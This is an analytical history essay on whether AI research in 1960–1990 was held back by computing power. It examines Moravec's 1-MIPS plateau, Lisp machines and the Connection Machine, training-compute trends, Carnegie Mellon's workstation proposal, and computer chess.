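It is unclear when the council first gave AI groups time on this machine. The best clue is Edinburgh Prolog, which Warren and his colleagues wrote for a DEC-10 in the later 1970s, so Edinburgh's researchers evidently had access to such a machine within a few years of Lighthill's report. In the same period, the council was planning its Interactive Computing Facility, a national network of machines for science and engineering. This suggests that the council had turned against the idea of a general science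 of machine intelligence but did not cut off its researchers' access to computers.

By 1983 Edinburgh's AI department also had a VAX, a newer Digital computer, for postgraduates taking courses. Undergraduates used the university's own time-sharing system. Several research groups had a PERQ, a single-user computer sold by the British company ICL. SERC was paying a group at Edinburgh to write AI software for the PERQ and to support AI programming languages nationwide. The department had supplied such languages to more than 200 laboratories around the world. Bundy expected several more multi-user computers soon.

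The department had only four academic staff at the time and seems to have lacked people more than machines. That may not have been true in 1974, when Britain's AI researchers had just failed to get the American computers they wanted. But they did get newer machines after 1973, during British AI's lean decade.

In 1984 SERC planned to phase out eight multi-user minicomputers, which Peter Brooke listed in a ministerial answer, the UK Parliament's *mini computers serc*. One was at Edinburgh, where more modern facilities would replace it. Brooke also said that the council's machines at Sussex and University College London were under-used. These computers served scientists and engineers in general, so his answer doesn't prove that AI researchers had all the computing power they wanted. A decade earlier, though, Sussex had been one of the two centers pressing for costly American hardware.

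### Lisp machines and the workstations that overtook them

The managers of SUMEX-AIM began to consider alternatives to time-sharing in about 1980. Their plan for the five years from 1981 included two VAX computers, partly because a single program could use far more memory on a VAX than on a PDP-10. But the VAX did not run Lisp well, according to Shortliffe. The managers upgraded their shared computer to a DEC 2060, one of the DEC-20 models, and started buying Lisp machines.

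A Lisp programmer does not have to declare whether an item will be a number, a list or something else, so the computer must check that two items are numbers before adding them. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions for these checks, but the Lisp machines that Symbolics sold had circuits that performed them during the addition. Each machine also served one person at a time, so other users could not slow it down.

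NIH paid for SUMEX-AIM's first Lisp machines, which came from Xerox. The project later got more machines from Xerox and Symbolics through NIH and DARPA funding and gifts from industry. But even in about 1985, in the middle of the boom, Shortliffe wrote that this kind of computing power was hard to get at all but a few universities. One reason was growing demand. About 80 percent of applicants to Stanford's doctoral program in computer science named AI as a possible specialty, up from 30 percent four years earlier.

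Shortliffe correctly predicted that networks of single-user machines would soon replace central computers in AI research, but many of those machines were not Lisp machines. The Lisp machine market collapsed around 1987, about two years after he had listed two Lisp machine makers, Symbolics and LMI, among the companies in a fast-growing AI industry.

These companies lost customers when the expert-system boom ended, and they also faced competition from cheaper general-purpose workstations. These were single-user computers that typically ran the Unix operating system on a standard processor. Workstation makers sold to engineers and scientists of every kind, so they could spread the cost of each new design over many more buyers.

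Special hardware could lose its speed advantage quickly. Suppose a Lisp machine ran AI programs four times as fast as a general-purpose computer of the same price. If general-purpose computers doubled in speed every 18 months, as Moravec estimates they did in the 1980s, they would catch up in three years unless the Lisp machine also improved. A small company with a shrinking market could hardly afford to keep redesigning its processor at that pace.

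Computing per dollar therefore rose during this part of the second winter. Investors in Lisp machine companies lost money, but a researcher with a fixed equipment budget could soon buy a faster computer than before. Laboratories still had to move their programs to new systems and change their working habits, and those without an equipment budget gained nothing from lower prices. But the Lisp machine makers failed partly because computing power had become so cheap, so their failure is poor evidence that AI researchers were running out of it.

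### The Connection Machine and other supercomputers

Unlike Lisp machines, the Connection Machine, made by the American company Thinking Machines, divided a problem among thousands of small processors that worked at the same time. Hanson suggested it as a possible exception to Moravec's account of AI's weak hardware, since he believed that AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990. Moravec replied that a handful of AI laboratories, including SRI, had received the CM-2 model with 4,096 processors, but that these machines got very little use.

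Moravec had tried a CM-2 himself. Its processors formed a grid, and communication between them was slow. The machine worked very well for calculations that fit a regular grid, such as simulating the stresses in a solid object. Moravec's program, however, combined readings from a robot's sensors into a map of the space around the robot. It had to repeatedly line up a grid of readings with a separate grid for the map, in different ways, and each time the processors had to exchange data through the slow connections.

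During a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen versions of the program and never got more than about 40 MIPS, or less than 10,000 instructions per second for each processor. The Sparc-2 workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the same work more cheaply. They would also have been available every day and much easier to program.

Moravec chose a task badly suited to the CM-2's design, so his one program is a poor measure of the machine's full power, but he said other users had the same experience. Robotics groups had also tried for decades to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. By his account, it usually took about five years to make the hardware and its programming tools usable, and by then a general-purpose computer offered the same power for less money. If their speed doubled every 18 months, general-purpose machines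 would become ten times as fast in five years.

In the same exchange, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, agreed that specialized hardware had generally been more trouble than it was worth, but he thought there were exceptions, especially when special circuits worked alongside a powerful general-purpose computer. Moravec accepted this for modems and graphics, though he thought the advantage might not last even there. A laboratory that bought an unusual machine therefore risked spending a great deal of money without giving its researchers much usable computing power.

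Conventional supercomputers were too expensive for AI. Most of the few that existed went to nuclear weapons laboratories or to the National Security Agency for codebreaking, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. Moravec claimed that the "few millions" spent on AI over the decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone kept it running. His total is too low, since Project MAC alone, at its yearly rate, would have spent several million dollars on AI within a decade. His point about upkeep was better. In a rough 1998 calculation, he assumed that even an ordinary workstation and its support cost $100,000 a year, as much as the researcher using it.

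The CM-5, a later Connection Machine, would have suited AI better. It used the same kind of processors as Sun's Sparc workstations and connected them more flexibly. But the smallest version cost a few million dollars, and Moravec knew of no AI project that could afford one.

Researchers could get some of the same benefit from workstations that their colleagues already had. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen of them at a time, for weeks over holiday periods, and said that many others did the same. Thirty machines like his Sparc-2 would have had a combined speed of 600 MIPS, fifteen times what he got from the CM-2, if the work could be split into largely independent parts. The method was unsuitable for controlling a robot from day to day, because the machines' regular users soon complained that everything had slowed down.

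## Did the computing power behind AI programs stand still from 1960 to 1990, and was lack of money the reason?

The typical AI program probably ran on a computer of about the same speed in the late 1980s as in the late 1960s. Falling budgets explain only part of this, because as computers got cheaper, researchers also bought more of them rather than faster ones. Meanwhile, the best-known learning programs used more and more computing, which seems at first to contradict a standstill.

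### Moravec's claim

In *The big freeze* (Moravec, 1998), the caption to a chart for his book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that between 1960 and 1990 the computers used in AI research became cheaper and more numerous "as funding decreased". This dilution, as he called it, absorbed the gains in efficiency, so the power available to individual AI programs stayed close to 1 MIPS, which he rated below that of an insect's brain. The cost per machine stopped falling in 1990, and power then doubled every year, reaching several hundred MIPS by 1998. He made exceptions for chess and for fields such as oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where the results were valuable enough to justify the largest computers.

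A draft of the same chapter, *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), gives typical prices. Some of the speeds in this table come from Moravec's other writing of the time.

| Period | Typical machine for AI | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Large computer | $10 million | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
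| Late 1980s | Workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990s | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995, over 100 in 1997 |

These are clearly round numbers, and Moravec gives conflicting accounts of where the series starts. In the draft, he says AI researchers were using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but elsewhere he says they had moved by then to medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars.

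The draft also claims that the money available fell as fast as computing became cheaper, but Moravec's evidence for this is the price of a single machine, not AI researchers' total spending on computers. The price of a typical machine can fall a thousandfold while total spending stays level, if the field buys a thousand times as many machines.

Moravec's captions are not consistent about funding either. An early version in the draft, "The long stall", mentions cheaper and more numerous machines but no fall in funding. The version for the book includes the words about funding, but *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version that extends the chart to 2000, omits them. Moravec may have been shortening the text, so the omission is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

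### How reliable is the figure of 1 MIPS?

Moravec had much better data on computers in general than on AI computers. His chart of price-performance, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), covers 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, and he put its data online. Students in a 1994 computer architecture class at New York University collected the data for 1987 to 1994. The chart of AI computers comes with no such data. It probably reflects what Moravec saw at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which were among the best-equipped AI centers, so it is unlikely to understate the computing power most researchers had.

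Using MIPS also causes problems, because the unit did not come into general use until the 1980s, according to *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). The researcher Knight, who rated 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967, had to combine about 30 characteristics of each machine, such as the time it took to do arithmetic. Anyone who rates a 1960s computer at 1 MIPS is converting older measurements of this kind. When Sandberg criticized the unit in the exchange with Hanson, Moravec replied that the test suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two, but he was talking about recent machines, which had standard tests.

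Moravec was also inconsistent about dates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that by 1974 the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at 1 MIPS for 20 years. That would put the start of the plateau in 1954, two years before the Dartmouth workshop. But his own chart shows AI computers rising from 0.1 to 1 MIPS by about 1960.

These errors are too small to overturn the claim. If computers in general became many thousands of times more powerful for the same money, it makes little difference whether the typical AI machine ran at 0.5 or 2 MIPS.

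A comment under the blog post *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) also provides some support from another laboratory. The commenter had worked for the group that developed MACSYMA, a program for symbolic mathematics, and had used a KL-10, a fast model of the PDP-10 that came out in 1975. The commenter thought that computers became cheaper but not faster in the ten years between the KL-10 and the Motorola 68020 chip of 1985, and considered the usual rating of 1 MIPS for the VAX 11/780 a gross overestimate. Workstations with Motorola's earlier chips were "terrible", according to the comment, and only the 68020 brought them back to the level of the KL-10.

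This is one person's memory, but it fits Moravec's account well. Digital gave Stanford's AI laboratory a KL-10 in the late 1970s, and Moravec rated that machine at 1.5 MIPS. A researcher who moved from it to a VAX a few years later would have had a slower computer.

The power available to a program also depended on how many people shared the machine. A researcher who exchanged a share of a busy 1-MIPS PDP-10 for a 1-MIPS workstation could get many times more power during working hours, although the machine was no faster. The gain was smaller outside working hours. The MACSYMA employee, for example, had the whole KL-10 as a personal computer on nights, weekends and holidays. Moravec's flat line is best understood as the most power one program could get when nobody else was using the machine.

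### Learning programs used steadily more computing

Training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a machine-learning system, grew throughout the period. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for 123 well-known systems. The 19 systems in the paper's trend for 1952 to 2010 range from about 30,000 FLOP to 200 trillion, with a doubling time of 21.3 months and a 95 percent confidence interval of 17 to 29 months. (The abstract gives the doubling time as 20 months and the conclusion as 18.) At 21.3 months per doubling, training compute would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. At the slow end of the interval, it would still have grown about 5,000-fold.

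OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives a similar picture. The original post covered only results since 2012, but OpenAI added older ones in 2019 and found that the computing used to train models doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, then every 3.4 months. It concluded that AI winters and periods of excitement had only "a small effect" on the computing used. In a footnote, OpenAI recommended Moravec's history of the period as a vivid account, but it didn't discuss how a thirty-year standstill could fit the steady growth it had found.

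The two findings can both be true because Moravec measured speed and the later studies measured total operations. A program can use more operations by running longer on the same machine. The trend line of Sevilla and colleagues passes through roughly 700,000 FLOP in 1960 and 80 billion in 1990. At a million operations per second, the 1960 total takes less than a second and the 1990 total takes about 23 hours. On computers of that time a FLOP often took several instructions, so the 1990 total might have taken several days, which was still possible for someone with a workstation.

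Researchers could therefore have followed the trend for thirty years on 1-MIPS machines by letting their programs run longer. They probably didn't always do so, since some of the systems must have run on faster computers. But the steady growth in training compute does not rule out the plateau, though it does imply that the plateau could not have lasted much longer. Another ten years at the same rate would have multiplied training compute by about 50, turning a 23-hour run into one of nearly seven weeks.

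Both studies also left out most of what AI researchers were doing. Sevilla and colleagues included only systems that learned from data, advanced the state of the art and met at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. OpenAI pointed out that its figures leave out expert systems, which attracted much of the investment before 2012. Moravec was describing the ordinary AI program, which from the 1960s to the 1980s was usually symbolic and involved no training. The computing power used to train famous neural networks could therefore have risen steadily while the computing power available to the average program stayed the same.

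The evidence that winters had little effect is weaker than it looks. The first system on OpenAI's chart is the perceptron of 1959, and the next is NETtalk, a network from the late 1980s that learned to pronounce English text. The same straight line would connect them whether growth was steady or stopped throughout the 1970s and then caught up. Sevilla and colleagues include more systems, but 19 systems in 58 years is still only about one every three years.

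If growth had stopped completely from 1974 to 1980, the systems of 1980 would have fallen about tenfold below the trend, given the usual doubling time. OpenAI aimed only to get its older estimates right to within an order of magnitude, so the error in a single estimate could be as large as that shortfall. The series are good evidence that training compute grew enormously between 1960 and 1990, but they are too imprecise to show whether growth paused for a few years when money was short.

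### The median machine or the fastest one?

In his 1998 comments, Hanson asked whether Moravec thought AI progress depended on the computer of the median researcher or on the most powerful one available to anyone in the field. If progress depended on the median, then spreading the money over many small machines held the whole field back. But if it depended on the maximum, a single laboratory with an exceptional computer could have kept AI moving while everyone else made do with 1 MIPS. In that case, Hanson said, Moravec had to show what the maximum was between 1960 and 1990.

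Moravec replied mainly that AI researchers could never afford a supercomputer, and that special hardware such as the Connection Machine had been little help. If he was right, the best machine in mainstream AI was not very far ahead of the typical one, and Hanson's distinction matters less than it seems to. But Moravec did not give the speed of the fastest AI machine in any year before 1990, so the factual question remained open.

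Sevilla and colleagues give a partial answer for learning systems. They looked separately at systems that used more training compute than any before them. Among the ten such systems up to 2009, training compute doubled every 19.9 months, about the same rate as for all the systems in their data. They warn that a few outliers can dominate a trend of this kind. These figures are again totals, so a record could come from a long run or a fast machine.

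Moravec also estimated the size of the dilution. He wrote that if someone had confiscated the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites and given it to the other 1 percent, each remaining site would have had 100 times as much computing power. He called this an advantage of about seven years, but thought the political fallout would probably have reduced funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that the remaining researchers would still come out ahead, because a tenth of the money for a hundredth of the researchers is ten times as much per person.

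The figure of seven years is based on computing power per dollar doubling every year, as Moravec believed it did in the 1990s. At the slower pace he gives for the 1960s and 1970s, a hundredfold advantage would have equaled about 13 years of growth.

Moravec then worked out a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a workstation and human-level AI needs a million times the power of one such machine. With the cost of computing halving every year, they would succeed in year 20. If the same computing budget went to only 10 researchers, their machines would be powerful enough in year 14. But he did not believe that so few people could do the necessary trial and error. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and a larger group has more chances to get lucky.

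Hanson correctly objected that the model was incomplete, since it left out how many trials were needed and how that number depends on the number of researchers. Neither of them had the data to fill the gap. Still, Moravec had made an important concession. If more researchers mean more useful experiments, the spread of machines from 1960 to 1990 was not simply a waste of computing power, because it let more people try out ideas even though each program got less speed.

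### How much could budget cuts explain?

Three quantities determine the power behind a program, if each machine runs one program at a time:

**power per program = computing budget × price-performance ÷ number of machines**

The calculation below uses round numbers to estimate how much of the plateau a fall in funding could explain. Moravec did not break the plateau down this way.

If price-performance rose 1,000-fold between 1960 and 1990 while the computing power per program stayed flat, the budget per machine must have fallen 1,000-fold, for example from $10 million to $10,000. Total spending on AI computers need not have fallen, because it could have been spread over more machines. The table shows how many machines would keep the power per program flat for different changes in total spending.

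| Total computing budget, 1960 to 1990 | Required growth in the number of machines |
|---|---|
| Fell by 90 percent | 100-fold |
| Fell by half | 500-fold |
| Stayed level | 1,000-fold |
| Rose tenfold | 10,000-fold |

A 90 percent budget cut would have been a disaster for the field, but it would explain only a factor of 10. Growth in the number of machines would have to explain the remaining factor of 100, or the full factor of 1,000 if the budget stayed level.

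The number of machines could plausibly have grown that much. Only a few centers did AI research around 1960. If they had ten suitable computers among them, growth of 100-fold to 1,000-fold would mean 1,000 to 10,000 machines by 1990. The special interest group on AI had 3,500 members in 1978, before personal workstations arrived. If the field had 3,500 machines by 1990, the total budget would have had to fall by about two thirds to keep the power per program flat, whereas with 10,000 machines it would not have had to fall at all. Neither figure comes from a count, but both are believable for a field in which many researchers had just acquired their own computer.

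The assumed 1,000-fold rise in price-performance may be too low. Moravec's own doubling times imply growth of about 100,000-fold over the thirty years. Nordhaus (2001) estimated in *The Progress of Computing* that computer performance grew by about 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. At that average rate, performance would grow roughly 500,000-fold in thirty years.

These larger figures are hard to reconcile with Moravec's account. If price-performance rose 100,000-fold and the price of a typical AI machine fell only 1,000-fold, that machine should have been 100 times as fast in 1990 as in 1960, but he says its speed hardly changed. The discrepancy may be partly because AI laboratories got unusually good value at the start, since Moravec describes Digital's early PDP computers as thrifty. Laboratories also kept machines for years after better ones had come out. The first computers on his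 chart ran at less than 1 MIPS, so rounding hides some of the growth in speed.

The numbers fit much better from the mid-1970s on. A suitable machine of about 1 MIPS cost $1 million then, and by 1990 a personal computer with the same speed cost about $1,000. The price fell a thousandfold in about 15 years, halving roughly every 18 months.

The unexplained factor of 100 is larger than the whole effect of a 90 percent budget cut, so Moravec's data are too rough to show how much of the plateau came from lost funding. But the more price-performance rose, the harder it is to explain the plateau by lost funding, because the budget cuts would have had to offset larger gains.

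### The plateau does not match the winters

AI computers did not get faster when money was plentiful, as they should have if a lack of money had kept them slow. *AI winter* gives the usual dates of the winters as 1974–80 and 1987–93, so only about nine of the thirty years between 1960 and 1990 fall in one. The plateau also covers most of the 1960s, when ARPA was paying for large new computers, and the boom of the early and mid-1980s.

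According to Moravec, funding improved somewhat in the 1980s, but the number of research groups had grown, which left only modest sums for computers. Many groups bought a VAX. This explanation is probably right, but it depends on the number of machines rather than a shortage of funding, because the field used the extra money to equip more people.

The end of the plateau is even harder to connect with funding. AI computers began getting much faster around 1990, about three years after the second winter began. By 1993, when that winter is usually said to have ended, the personal computers many AI researchers used ran at 10 MIPS. They had gained more speed during a few years of drought than in the whole boom before it.

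Funding may take time to affect hardware, because a laboratory keeps using the machines it already has. This delay could explain why speeds did not fall as soon as a winter began, but it does not explain why they rose after 1990, since most of the machines left over from the boom were slow.

### Researchers wanted computers of their own

Many researchers preferred a personal machine to a share of a faster one. The best evidence is Carnegie Mellon University's *Proposal for a Joint Effort in Personal Scientific Computing*, which its computer science department sent to computer manufacturers in August 1979, during what most accounts call the first winter. The department, home to one of the three main American AI centers, wanted a partner to help it replace time-sharing with a network of personal computers, roughly one for each of the 200 researchers it expected to have in the mid-1980s.

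The proposal asked for a machine that could run a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS. The department compared this to a medium-sized time-shared computer of 1979 and expected a machine that fast to cost around $10,000 by the mid-1980s. The plan fits Moravec's plateau, because each researcher would have on their desk about the speed that a whole laboratory had shared ten years earlier.

The department had good reasons for this choice. Computers were getting cheaper while skilled people were getting more expensive, so it made sense to waste some computing power to save researchers' time. "We must stop worrying about idle machine cycles," the proposal said. On a shared computer, big jobs had to run at 4 a.m., and even simple editing became intolerably slow in the afternoon. A personal machine would give the same service at any hour. It could also redraw a detailed screen instantly, which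 a time-sharing system could not do for all its users at once.

According to the proposal, the same investment per user that paid for a small share of a computer and a crude terminal in 1979 would buy each user a powerful machine by the mid-1980s. If many personal 1-MIPS computers replace a shared one, Moravec's chart shows a standstill, even though spending per researcher has not fallen and every researcher has more computing power than before.

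At the hoped-for price, 200 machines would have cost $2 million. If large and small computers had offered the same speed per dollar, that sum could have bought a single 200 MIPS machine. In practice, a computer that fast might have cost far more or not existed. The department was not trying to buy the fastest machine it could afford, though it expected to divide some large tasks among idle computers on the network, which would have given a few programs more than 1 MIPS when they needed it.

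The department also wanted improvements other than speed. Each machine was to have an address space of at least 2³⁰ bytes, about 900 times as much as a program on a PDP-10 could address directly. Far fewer symbolic programs would then run out of address space, even if they ran no faster. The department asked for high-resolution color screens and audio equipment as well.

Carnegie Mellon's plan is only one case, and it covered all of computer science, not just AI. The department was trying to interest manufacturers, so it had a reason to make personal computing sound attractive. It also said that a partner would help it get the hardware sooner than it could otherwise afford, so money was a constraint. With a larger budget, it might have asked for faster personal machines.

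But the proposal was in line with what many others came to want. In the early 1980s Raj Reddy and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon promoted a minimum specification for academic workstations that became known as the "3M computer": a megabyte of memory, a million pixels on the screen and a speed of a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). *The next generation of personal computers*, written about six years after the proposal, says the proposal's forecasts were remarkably similar to the workstations then appearing. It also says that prototypes based on the proposal and on similar work elsewhere had been extremely influential in bringing personal computing to universities.

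This preference helps explain why the plateau ended when it did. While researchers were moving from shared to personal computers, the number of machines could grow much faster than the number of people. Once most researchers had their own, that growth slowed, and few of them needed a computer that was cheaper but no faster. If a laboratory kept spending a few thousand dollars on each replacement, all of the improvement in price-performance then went into speed. The yearly doubling that Moravec reports for AI computers after 1990 matches his estimate for computers in general in that decade, so it can be explained without an increase in spending per machine.

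Since about 2010, spending has become more concentrated in the largest projects. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, much faster than computers were improving. OpenAI attributed the growth up to 2018 mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that growth at the frontier slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. One plausible explanation it gives is that between 2010 and 2018 experiments were small compared with the computing power available, until developers realized that larger ones gave good results. If so, researchers used less computing power than they could have for several years after the last winter ended.

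## Did the parts of AI with more computing power advance faster?

Chess programs had far more computing power than the rest of AI, speech recognition had somewhat more, and both advanced faster than most of the field. Expert systems and Cyc had plenty of money but made little lasting progress. This pattern supports the view that weak computers held AI back, but less strongly than it seems to, because faster machines were bound to help some of these fields more than others.

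### Machines or ideas?

AI researchers have argued about computing power since the field began. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, John McCarthy and three colleagues conceded that computers might be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines. When McCarthy reviewed Lighthill's report in 1974, he listed several weaknesses of AI research, such as papers that announced a new feat without explaining how the program worked, but he did not include slow computers.

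Moravec took the opposite view in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), an essay he wrote as a student at Stanford. He compared AI to early aviation, in which inventors with weak engines struggled to get off the ground. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Engineers could refine the wings once they had a clumsy aircraft to experiment with, and he expected AI researchers to improve wasteful programs in the same way.

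Moravec estimated how far a PDP-10 fell short of human vision. He assumed that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to an image of a million points ten times a second, which makes 10,000 passes over the image every second. A PDP-10 took about 160 seconds for one pass, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000 to allow for shortcuts, and put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems in general at about a million.

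McCarthy replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that AI's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful. He also thought existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. He noted that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could run all 1,000 operations on a single picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the newer KL-10 would need only about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if Moravec really knew a brute-force solution to vision, he should be able to demonstrate it.

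This was a good objection, because slow hardware explains why a robot could not interpret what it saw while it was moving, but not why no program could interpret one photograph over a weekend. However, nobody gets such a program right at the first attempt. At 44 hours a run, a researcher with sole use of a PDP-10 could test fewer than 200 versions a year, while on a machine a million times faster each run would take a fraction of a second. Moravec had made this point in general terms, arguing that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. On this view, computing power matters partly because it helps people find the missing ideas. McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase, so the two men disagreed less than their slogans suggest.

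They also had different tasks in mind. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec accepted that the claim of sufficient hardware can seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton generalized the case for computing power. He argued that general methods that can use ever more computing, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on what researchers know about a subject. He thought researchers kept relying on their own knowledge because they tend to work as if computing power were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. That assumption was close to the truth for someone whose programs had run at about 1 MIPS for an entire career.

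Sara Hooker, another computer scientist, was more cautious in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. If she is right, asking whether machines or ideas held AI back is misleading, because the available machines also influence which ideas researchers consider promising.

### The combinatorial explosion

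Lighthill blamed many of AI's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. If he was right, faster computers would probably have helped very little.

If a program has *b* options at every step, looking *d* steps ahead means checking *b* to the power *d* sequences. A computer *k* times as fast can look only log *k* / log *b* steps further in the same time. The table applies this formula to a machine 1,000 times as fast.

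| Options at each step | Extra steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 35, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position | 1.9 |
| 250, roughly the number in the board game Go | 1.3 |

Hardware that doubles in power every two years takes 20 years to improve that much. Lighthill was also concerned about programs with large stores of knowledge. Each additional fact a program can use gives it more to try, so it may take longer to reach a conclusion.

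McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognized the problem from the beginning. They used the word "heuristic" for any device that reduces the explosion, and a good one can help more than a much faster computer. Chess programs use a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that one move leads to an even position at worst. If it then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning a piece, it can reject that move without checking the other replies. This never changes the program's choice of move, but it greatly reduces the number of positions to check. According to *A short history of computer chess*, a program with alpha-beta pruning needs about five times the speed to look one move further ahead. Without pruning, it would need closer to 35 times the speed.

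Another way to limit the explosion is to divide the problem. With ten options at each step, there are a trillion possible 12-step plans. If the programmer can identify three intermediate goals, the program can search for four separate three-step plans, which takes only 4,000 checks. That is 250 million times fewer, a far larger gain than any 1970s budget could have bought in hardware. Moravec made a similar point about evolution and engineering, which both build complicated things in stages. The effort grows exponentially with the size of each stage, but only in proportion to the number of stages. But someone still has to find the right stages, and McCarthy thought this kind of idea was missing.

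Lighthill's argument applies to blind search through long chains of choices, but many programs do not search through sequences of actions. An edge detector, for example, does a fixed amount of work for each point in an image, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can process 1,000 times as many images in the same time. The argument is therefore a poor guide to vision, where the amount of work grows in proportion to the amount of data.

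### Computer chess

Chess provides the best record of how computing power affects performance, because game results measure a program's strength and programmers know how many positions it examines. Chess was also the clearest exception to the plateau. Moravec lists IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel among the sponsors of computer chess since 1960. These companies lent their best machines because a winning program brought them free advertising.

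Chess programmers could use supercomputers without buying them. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec explained that the manufacturers were testing the Control Data and Cray machines used for chess before shipping them to weapons laboratories. Borrowed time was enough for a tournament, which takes only a few days, but a robotics laboratory needs a computer all year.

Special-purpose hardware also worked unusually well for chess. Ken Thompson and a colleague at Bell Laboratories built a machine called Belle from many hundreds of chips, which cost about $20,000 in total. According to *A short history of computer chess*, Belle could examine about 180,000 positions per second, compared with about 5,000 for the million-dollar supercomputers of the time. The rules of chess do not change, so circuits for finding legal moves remain useful, whereas special-purpose vision computers were often obsolete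 by the time they worked. Belle's advantage therefore came from good design for a very narrow task, and its parts cost less than many AI laboratories spent on a general-purpose computer.

The table uses figures from that history, Moravec, the Chess Programming Wiki and IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*. A ply is one turn by one player.

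| Machine | Positions per second | Search depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle in the early 1970s, as ordinary software | 200 | 4 plies at first | — |
| Programs on supercomputers, 1970s | About 5,000 | 7 plies | Respectable play |
| Belle with special circuits, early 1980s | 160,000 to 180,000 | 8 to 9 plies | Title of chess master in 1983 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 14 plies on average | Beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion |

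These depths fit the explosion formula well. Deep Blue was about 1,100 times as fast as Belle. If each extra ply requires five times the speed, Deep Blue should have searched about 4.4 plies deeper, or 12 to 13 in total. It averaged 14, partly because its builders had tuned the rules for choosing which lines to search more deeply.

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson tested the effect of search depth by playing two versions of the chess machine Belle against each other in series of 20 games, with one version searching a ply deeper than the other. At shallow depths, the results fitted an earlier estimate that doubling a program's speed would add about 100 points to its rating. The gains became smaller when he extended the experiment to deeper searches. Because the two versions differed only in search depth, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between two fields.

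Chess was also a test of McCarthy's views. In his 1974 review, he wrote that master-level play would take more than better tree search. Programs would have to recognize patterns corresponding to "chess ideas" and analyze parts of a position separately. He was still optimistic, and had bet £250 that programs would get past the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. *Chess and Informatics* describes a bet from that period by David Levy, an International Master, that no computer would beat him by 1978. Levy won his match that year, although he lost a game to the program Chess 4.7.

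Belle then became a master by brute-force search, without the pattern recognition that McCarthy had expected it to need. *Chess and Informatics* gives the first master rating to Cray Blitz in 1981, shortly before Belle, but that program also relied on exceptional computing power. McCarthy was wrong about what chess at this level required, but he might have replied that such programs taught researchers little about intelligence. He valued chess as a test bed for ideas, and Deep Blue's builders said their machine had no intelligence, only raw speed, large collections of openings and endgames, and scoring rules tuned with grandmasters. Computing power clearly produced better play, but whether that counts as progress in AI depends on whether the goal was to win games or to understand thinking.

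### How much of the improvement does computing power explain?

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure how much computing power contributed to five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein structure prediction. Computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in performance in chess and 49 percent in Go. Across all five fields, the share ranged from 49 to 94 percent, according to MIT News.

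The researchers found that a tenfold increase in computing power added about 240 points to a chess program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. A player with a 240-point advantage should score about 80 percent against the weaker player, counting a draw as half a win. Moravec's chart of computer chess provides a rough check. It shows ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew about ten-million-fold, or about 270 points for each tenfold increase.

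Weather forecasting followed a similar pattern. Ten times as much computing power improved predictions three days ahead by a third of a degree. In both cases, computing power has to keep multiplying to produce steady gains. If the computing power available in such a field stops growing, this source of improvement ends, however fast the machines already are.

"Explained" is a statistical term here, and means that performance and computing power rose closely together. Two quantities that both rise steadily for 50 years will be closely correlated even if neither causes the other. Chess programs also improved in many other ways over the decades, such as by acquiring bigger libraries of openings, and programmers learned from each other's mistakes. Thompson, Ge and Manso also included changes in algorithms that programmers needed to use the additional power. A share of 88 percent therefore does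 not mean that faster machines running unchanged programs would have achieved 88 percent of the progress.

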